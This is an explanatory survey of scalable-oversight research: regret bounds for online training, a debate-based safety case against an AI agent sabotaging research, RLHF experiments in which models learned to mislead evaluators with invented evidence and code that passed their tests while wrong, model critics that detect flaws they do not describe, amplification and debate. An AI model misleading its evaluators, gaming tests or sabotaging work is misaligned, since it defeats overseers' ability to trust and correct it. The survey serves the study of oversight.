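Suppose ρ is 1, k is 100 and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the total loss is at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or an average of 0.1 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it is at most one million, or an average of 0.01. The limit on the total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the limit on the average shrinks towards zero. Over the first 10,000 decisions, the bound guarantees nothing, because it allows a total loss of 10,000, which is the largest loss possible.

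At a thousand decisions an hour, a five-hour retraining cycle gives a k of 5,000 and a weekly cycle gives 168,000. After the same number of decisions, the limit on the average loss is about 34 times higher with weekly retraining. Weekly retraining would need more than a thousand times as many decisions to reach the same limit.

### From single decisions to the total

The first half of the proof splits the total loss into losses from single decisions. For each output the system could give at a given step, Christiano considers the utility we would expect if the system gave that output and then behaved like an aligned model from then on. The loss from a decision is this utility for the aligned model's output minus the same utility for the system's actual output. Harm that a decision causes years later therefore counts in full at the step when the system makes the decision.

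Suppose a system makes three decisions, and an aligned model would achieve a utility of 100. The system's first decision loses 2, so aligned behaviour from then on would achieve 98. Its second decision is as good as the aligned model's, so the figure stays at 98. Its third loses 1, which leaves 97. The total shortfall of 3 is the sum of the separate losses. This always holds, because each decision's loss is measured from the best outcome still available after the previous decision.

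The second half uses a standard result about online learning, in which a learner makes a decision, sees the loss, adjusts its parameters and moves on. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, then gradient descent with a fixed step size satisfies

regret ≤ D² / (2η) + η × G² × T / 2

Here D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, G is the steepest slope of the loss, and η is the step size. Small steps make the first term large because they take a long time to reach the best parameters, while large steps make the second term large because they change the parameters too much after each decision. With D and G both at 1 and a million decisions, a step size of either 0.01 or 0.0001 gives a limit of 5,050. The best step size is 0.001, which gives a limit of 1,000, the square root of a million. Christiano's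 bound has the same square root, multiplied by ρ for the size of the losses and by k for the delay.

### Neural networks, unknown utilities and irreversible decisions

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so this result does not apply to them directly. Christiano replies that if gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, aligned and unaligned models both suffer. The system only has to do as well as the best aligned model that training can find. Anyone proposing an alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one.

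Some mathematical results support this reply. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) proves that total regret over T decisions can grow as slowly as √T even without convexity. At each step, the learner adds a random disturbance to its past losses and finds the parameters that would have minimised the total. This requires an optimiser that can come close to finding those parameters, which Suggala and Netrapalli consider reasonable because gradient descent seems to manage it for deep networks. But the bound on regret also grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.5. For a small network with a million parameters, and every other constant set to 1, the bound guarantees nothing until about 10^18 decisions.

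Christiano was willing to reconsider if experiments showed problems with online training. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found one in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. The larger models improved at first, but all the models eventually got worse. The decline began straight after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for a model with 83 million parameters. Increasing model size delayed the decline, but with diminishing returns. A developer could probably avoid some of this by occasionally restarting from an earlier checkpoint, as Wolf's team did to escape overoptimisation.

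The true utility of a decision is also unknown when the system makes it, since the best choice may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned model according to reasonable expectations at the time, rather than in every possible course of events. The objective is still hard to specify, because someone has to form those expectations and turn them into a score.

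Christiano sets irreversible decisions aside as a separate problem. The bound technically still applies to them, but ρ becomes as large as everything at stake, so the bound is useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner with no other information can't tell them apart, and it can't safely find out by trying. Most guarantees of low regret assume that such irreversible choices never arise. Others judge the learner only against what it could still achieve, so an agent already in Hell counts as a success because it can't do any better there.

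The agent can ask a mentor for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that, in general, such an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, however, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk approaches zero.

The 2025 result extends this to earning high reward, provided the agent can recognise situations unlike those it has seen. Learning is extremely slow if situations differ in many ways. If they differ along ten dimensions, cutting the limit on average loss to a tenth would take about 10^22 times as many decisions, compared with 100 times under Christiano's bound. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor's performance, so it doesn't protect against the mentor's own mistakes.

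### A safety case that relies on continued training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) applies the low-stakes argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The paper outlines how a developer might argue that the agent won't sabotage its research, for example by faking results. In the paper's setting, the agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and hands over a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

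The developers train the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer before a judge. They have to defend four claims:

1. The agent has learned to debate well.
2. An agent that debates well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases.
3. That share won't rise past a set limit while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

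The third claim depends on continued online training. After release, the developers still use debate to assess every answer and action, with the same reward as before, and update the model every k steps. An agent that behaved honestly only to get through training would therefore still be in training.

The sketch's fourth claim allows for errors. Nobody can tell which mistakes would get past the judge, so Buhl's team treats every mistake as the work of a competent saboteur. Safety then depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million.

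But the same error rate also allows ten errors in one run out of ten and none in the others, which would mean sabotage in 10% of runs. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for runs to coordinate, but it doesn't prevent errors from clustering within a run. As a further check, the developers put the finished paper through several more debates and use it only if it passes them all.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after developers have built it, whereas in established safety engineering the case helps to manage risks throughout a system's life. In the 2025 sketch, for example, online training may make the agent more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer actions than it did at launch. The developers would then have to redo the calculation for the fourth claim.

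Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques are good enough to make their argument strong. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but systematic ones, such as those caused by a shared bias, would not. A footnote adds the cost of the remaining errors to Christiano's bound:

total loss ≤ constant × (ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε × T)

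Here ε is the share of cases the agent still gets wrong when training has gone as planned. The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so its average never shrinks. With ρ at 1, k at 100, ε at 1% and the constant at 1, the limits on the average loss are:

| Decisions | From slow adaptation | From remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
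| 10 billion | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |

Retraining after every decision would divide the first column of losses by 100 and leave the second unchanged. With constant retraining, the policy no longer has to handle situations it hasn't trained on, but the evaluators still have to judge each new situation correctly. The formula also treats ε as fixed, but ε can rise if training pushes the policy towards answers that evaluators misjudge.

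### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known correct answers, so they could check the evaluators as well as the models.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

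Wen's team used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so it rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
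|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgments that were wrong, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgments that were wrong, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. The approval rates for wrong outputs come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change. With the task-specific reward, people choosing between two options were wrong more often than if they had guessed.

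Evaluators got worse even though they tried just as hard. Those in the reading task used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and its arguments were less likely to contradict themselves. Its faulty programs were harder to read, which led evaluators to rely more on testing, and the programs often passed all the evaluators' tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but it often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

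Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than before. So RL alone does not seem to make a model misleading, which fits Christiano's view that the objective is the main difficulty.

### Why fresher labels would not repair this

Suppose a developer notices the problem and asks the same evaluators to label the latest outputs. They would now approve about 651 of every 1,000 wrong answers to the reading questions, up from about 410 before RLHF with the task-specific reward. The new labels would contain more mistakes than the old ones, and a reward model trained on them would score convincing wrong answers even higher. Collecting labels every hour would only repeat this faster. Relabelling helped in Wolf's experiments because the gold model, unlike these evaluators, was right by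 definition.

The evaluators could have done better with more time, since the correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to pay for fewer, slower judgments than for frequent quick ones. This is close to Shlegeris's view of oversight as a matter of cost.

### A dispute about the experiment

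The result may exaggerate how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not check whether it was true. The policy saw only the start of the passage, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to work out the answer. In the programming task, the problem description was cut short about a third of the time.

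They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. This time they gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, used the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed roughly the same in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage explains much of the gain in accuracy, but not the whole difference between the two experiments.

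Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often have no time to check a long source. That is a fair description of many evaluators, but a developer would normally let the policy read the text it has to answer questions about. If the policy can't find the right answer, it can do little to increase its reward except make its answers sound right.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain models on the programming task, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism is about how the model came to be misleading, and it doesn't change the finding that people approved far more of its wrong answers even with the full passage in front of them. So the original experiment is good evidence that evaluators can get worse as a policy changes, but weak evidence of how much this happens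 in a well-built training run.

### Better-informed evaluators

Later studies confirm that people miss errors in work that looks finished, even when the model wasn't trained on their approval. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty without failing obviously. When people missed the hidden faults, they were often highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

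The review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts. People take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. Wen's policies had learned to satisfy two of these checks by inventing quotations and writing programs that passed simple tests. The developers had some reason to trust unit tests, which presumably work well on code that nobody has optimised to pass them.

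Showing people more of the model's output doesn't necessarily help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, which is when an oversight method has to help most, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

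Showing evaluators the consequences of advice looks more promising. *RLHS* (2025) tested a form of RLHF in which evaluators rate a model's advice only after seeing a simulation of what would happen if someone followed it. For instance, a shopper might approve of a confident recommendation at first, but not after seeing that the product lacks a feature they need. Across three simulated advice tasks and experiments with people, this training produced advice that served users better than training on immediate reactions did, and users remained satisfied.

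The ratings in this method are no more recent than in ordinary RLHF, so the improvement comes from what the evaluators know. The method also partly answers the objection that nobody can observe a decision's true utility in time, since a simulation can estimate it within minutes. But the estimate is only as good as the simulator, and a single simulated outcome may miss consequences that develop over many stages. A policy trained for long enough on these ratings could also learn to give advice that turns out well only in the simulation.

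## Amplification: using the model to help people judge it

More time would have helped Wen's evaluators, but some work would take one person too long to judge, or requires knowledge they lack. In amplification, the model being trained, or an earlier version of it, does part of the evaluator's work. The helper improves during training, so evaluators may be able to keep up with the model they are judging.

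### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into smaller ones. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the results to answer the original question. The model then learns to give that answer by itself, in a single step.

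One example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost can be split into construction and maintenance. Someone still has to decide how much money a shorter journey is worth. The method has no separate score for a good answer, so the person's values enter through the way they combine the answers to the smaller questions.

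At first the model answers at random, so the person has to work out answers unaided. The model learns to copy these simple answers, and the person can then combine them into slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. At each point, a person working with several copies of the model does a little better than one copy alone, so the training target improves as the model does. In RLHF with a fixed reward model, by contrast, the judge stays the same as the policy changes.

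To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they split questions and combine answers, and then produces the training data. The imitator can go out of date, as a reward model can, because the main model's answers keep changing. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept recording new decisions by the person and retraining the imitator throughout the run.

### One step of the shortest-path task

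The 2018 experiments used five artificial tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In the shortest-path task, the model receives a description of a network of up to 64 points joined by one-way links and outputs the number of links in the shortest route between two points. The algorithm can check whether a given link exists and pick a random neighbour of a point, but it has to get all other information from the model.

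Suppose there are two routes from A to D: A→B→D and A→C→E→D. To find the distance from A to D, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It checks for a direct link from A to D and finds none.
2. It asks the model which point comes first on the shortest route. The half-trained model answers C.
3. It confirms that A links to C.
4. It asks how far D is from C. The model answers 2.
5. It adds 1 and returns 3.

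The correct distance is 2, so the model trains on a wrong answer. But it also trains on the question from step 2, which the algorithm splits into different subquestions. The algorithm takes the model's suggestion, C, and gets an alternative, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of A. If the alternative is B, it asks the model how far D is from each, gets 1 for B and 2 for C, and returns B. Once the model has learned to answer B, the algorithm computes the distance as 1 + 1 = 2, so the training target improves without anyone changing the algorithm or supplying the correct answer.

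| Task | Question | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after repeating the same shuffle up to 63 times? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through a chain of others? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing this one? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point from another? | 24,000 |
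| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them, far more than an expert could provide.

These results show that training can remain stable while its target changes. They don't show whether people can split real problems into parts, because the algorithm already had a method for splitting these ones. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called it preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from people.

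### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) applies a similar idea to RLHF. Developers first train an assistant on a task that people can judge unaided. The assistant then helps people judge a harder task. Developers train a reward model on these judgments and use it to train the next agent, which can help people judge an even harder task.

For example, a person training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read a whole novel to score it. AI assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can use ordinary RLHF to train an assistant to do it.

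In the iterated amplification experiments, the algorithm and the copies produced an answer for the model to imitate, whereas in recursive reward modelling the person and the assistants judge an answer the policy has written. The policy can therefore write a better novel than they could, as long as they recognise it as better. It can also learn to produce whatever they mistakenly score highly, so overoptimisation remains a risk. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* treats the method as a form of iterated amplification, and warns that the assistants' jobs must cover every aspect of quality. If none of them checks whether the plot makes sense, training may push it in any direction.

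### Summarising whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on assisted judgments from real people. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so comparing summaries of whole books would have been very slow.

The team split each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated the process until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the summarising model with reinforcement learning. Above the lowest level, labelers compared summaries of summaries without seeing the original text. Each of these tasks took less than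 a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

For the final test, labelers read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, which some human-written summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than people's and often read like lists of events.

Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only that passage, described a marriage proposal. A labeler at the next level could not have noticed the mistake, and might even have marked down a summary for leaving out such an important event. Wu and colleagues thought letting labelers consult the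 original text might have helped, but it would have complicated the task, and their models could read only short texts.

Training at the higher levels was also difficult. Each improvement to the model changed the summaries it later had to combine, so its inputs no longer matched those it had trained on. Training on every level worked no better than training on only the first group of passages and their combined summary. The last large model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team did not establish why.

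### Critiques written by a model

An assistant can also point out faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise what a text says about a given topic and to criticise such summaries. Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries came from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

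| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that labelers found | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws that were valid, in summaries with planted flaws | 73% | 71% |

The critiques barely changed the share of false alarms. Labelers reported more flaws in total, however, so the number of false alarms still rose.

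A critic helps only if it describes the flaws it can detect. To test whether models do this, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two summaries. One used the model's own estimate of whether each summary was flawed, and the other used people's judgements of how serious its written critiques were. The first method chose better summaries, and the difference did not shrink with larger models. The models apparently detected some flaws that they did not describe.

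*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained with RLHF to review code. For most of the training data, contractors planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT and recorded them, which made it easier to tell good critiques from bad ones. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' own 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, although they typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

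CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

The team then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down that much only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

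Both projects measured assisted judgment but did not train a policy on it. McAleese and colleagues said the ideal test would be to compare policies trained on assisted and unassisted labels, but that this was too expensive. They also warned that critics might add consistent biases to the labels, which could make RLHF less effective. Catching more errors in existing answers is encouraging, but a policy rewarded for passing the review could learn to make errors that the critic misses. Debate, which trains a critic to oppose the answer, is one response to this problem.

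### Sandwiching: non-experts, a model and experts

Researchers can't tell whether an assisted judgment is right without a better judge to compare it with. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggested a design, now called sandwiching, that provides one. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did.

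For instance, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or medical literature. Everyone would be in a similar position when overseeing a model more capable than any expert.

A reader of Cotra's post objected that training would produce work that only looks good to its supervisors. The experts in a sandwiching experiment can expose such work, but no such experts will be available for the most capable models. The aim is therefore to find methods that succeed on the first attempt, before any expert has corrected them.

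In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about 5,000-word stories that participants had five minutes to read. With the assistant, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

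The results come from four people per task, each answering 100 questions. The design requires participants who lack the relevant skill or knowledge, so the team excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help. These two scored 84% and 89% unaided, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. Participants didn't train the model, and an answer key replaced the experts, so the experiment shows that help from a model can improve people's answers, but not that non-experts can align a model as well as experts could. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes in its review of work on human-AI teams that the size of the benefit also depends on the task.

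### Asking users before the work begins

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used the sandwich design to test a way of helping people before the model does the work. Their system splits a short request for a website into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". The system records the preference and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, it writes a requirements document for a coding agent to follow.

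The team tested it on 37 websites. A language model wrote a detailed document for each real site, which represented the user's true wishes. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, saw this document and played a non-expert user. A third model acted as the expert and measured the share of requirements that the system's document met.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Ordinary chat | Tree of decisions |
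|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is the tree's gain over ordinary chat with Gemini, which gave worse results than no conversation. Compared with the coding tools, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude.

Zhou and colleagues also used RL to train a smaller model to ask the questions, but did not train the model that wrote the document. One version was penalised only when the simulated user replied "don't care". Its average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536, but its scores fell on two of the three parts of the document left out of training. Adding a reward from a judge that could see the true requirements raised the average to 0.559. So most of the improvement depended on information that a real non-expert could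 not have supplied.

There is little evidence from real users. One hired non-expert worked through ten cases, and the documents improved as the person answered more questions. The simulated users had a complete description of what they wanted, whereas real customers may not have made up their minds, or may pick an option they don't understand. The team warns that the system could build on an early misunderstanding until it settles on the wrong goal.

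### Judgments that don't split, and errors that multiply

All these methods assume that a person can do better by dividing the work, but some judgments may not be divisible. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds slowly through a novel, where each sign is too minor to appear in a chapter summary. Saunders and colleagues point out that dividing a question can become circular. A question about solving climate change may raise questions about the economy, whose answers depend on the effects of climate change.

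Splitting a task into parts can also leave the original question unaddressed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating parts of a task helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The parts covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

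Even when a task can be split into parts, small errors can compound. If an answer depends on 64 parts, each correct 99% of the time, and errors are independent, all of them will be correct only 53% of the time. If each part is correct 99.9% of the time, this rises to 94%.

Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a problem doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the result, and the next round starts from a better model. The finished model may also learn to handle the problem whole, without splitting it. They add that human organisations often achieve more than any individual could. But Wu's project shows that more training at higher levels does not always bring the expected improvement.

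*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a more cautious defence of splitting up hard research questions. Some parts will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how much one experiment reveals about whether a model is scheming. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often this is true of alignment research. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate or step-by-step supervision for agents in commercial use.

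Cross-checks can stop some errors from spreading. The shortest-path algorithm checks that the model's suggested point is a neighbour, then compares it with an alternative. The 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling suggests using several assistants, or training some to look for the others' mistakes, but leaves open whether this would be enough.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains one policy to split a task, solve the parts and evaluate the results. The policy earns more reward for a split when the parts cover more of the task, which discourages it from leaving something out. The gains were largest when the parts depended on one another. However, this training relies on tasks with verified outcomes, and amplification is most needed for tasks without them.

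*RecurSE* (2026) trains a judge without using correct answers in the reward. The judge grades a text against a list of rules, and a copy of the judge scores the reasoning behind the grades. On a set of examples checked by people, this training raised the performance of a nine-billion-parameter judge by 12.9 points and of a larger judge by 3.9. The improvement eventually stops, and with further training the judge gets worse at unfamiliar tasks. Developers therefore still need a small set of human-checked examples to decide when to stop training.

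## Debate: training a critic against the model being judged

A policy can learn to make errors that a fixed critic, such as CriticGPT, misses. In debate, the critic keeps training too. It earns reward when the judge rejects the policy's answer, so it gains by exposing any new way the policy finds to pass off wrong answers as right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, but for years most experiments tested judges on debates between models that had not been trained to win them.

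### The game

In debate, a zero-sum game, two players see a question, each give an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which player said the most true and useful things. The players can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

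Suppose a judge asks two players where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first player points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, temperatures and much else, but the debate follows a single line of argument. If both players choose their best reply at each turn, the outcome is evidence about all the lines of argument they left out.

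Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test for each kind of judge and task. They worried that people accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, which would let a player win with a popular falsehood. The rules at least don't force either player to lie, because both may give the same answer.

### What a limited judge can decide

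Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, suggests that debate could help a judge settle harder problems than it could alone. Suppose the judge can only do calculations that take a reasonable amount of time. If one AI supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. If two AIs argue against each other for enough rounds, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

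For example, suppose one player claims there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are actually 168. The player must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so if the player's two figures add up to 169, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, the first player splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check some additions and that one number. A debate about the primes below a trillion would take about 40 rounds.

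*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the transcript the judge has to read, and proves that very few can be enough even for complex problems. This result and the one by Irving and colleagues both assume perfect players, and Irving and colleagues call theirs an analogy.

"AI safety via debate" also describes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Both players could see the image, but the judge could not. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel of the digit to the judge. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

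| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest player's wins if the liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column slightly overstates debate's advantage, because there the judge chooses between two digits instead of ten. In the column before it, the judge chooses among all ten and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, yet the honest player's win rate is still higher than the random-pixel figure. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each pixel for both players by trying thousands of continuations on the judge. The experiment therefore suggests that honesty is the better strategy in this game, but not that training would discover it. The players also couldn't lie about the pixels themselves.

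### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, the opponent always knows which half of the range contains the false count, but real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this happened when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from plausible steps, with an error that neither side could locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

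A simplified example uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody knows how to factor such numbers efficiently.

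The judge can't side with a debater just because they say there must be an error somewhere, since a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. If one claim in a thousand is false, checking a claim at random exposes it 0.1% of the time, so the judge can barely distinguish the flawed argument from a correct one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that were small enough to search for errors or would still hold despite a few.

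### Putting probabilities on the claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the subject of the next round, and in the last round the judge checks a claim directly. The prover gains reward for errors in the estimates only if it names their direction correctly.

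In the factoring example, suppose the prover divides the range into 100 parts and claims for each part that it contains no factor, when exactly one does. The estimator gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't find the false claim either, so it almost always picks a true one and gains almost nothing, because the estimate is off by only one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator using not much more computation than the prover can always find probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth.

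The estimator can use the same strategy against a correct argument, which is why the new rules require an honest prover's argument to be stable:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. These studies lose their majority only if at least ten of them are wrong. If ten at random are wrong, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps fails if any one step is wrong. If one step at random is wrong, each has a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

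The number of training debates needed before the reward carries useful information grows as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is around 64 debates for the drug claim and a million for the proof. The limit on the estimator's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so in practice the prover would have to split its argument into only a few pieces per round.

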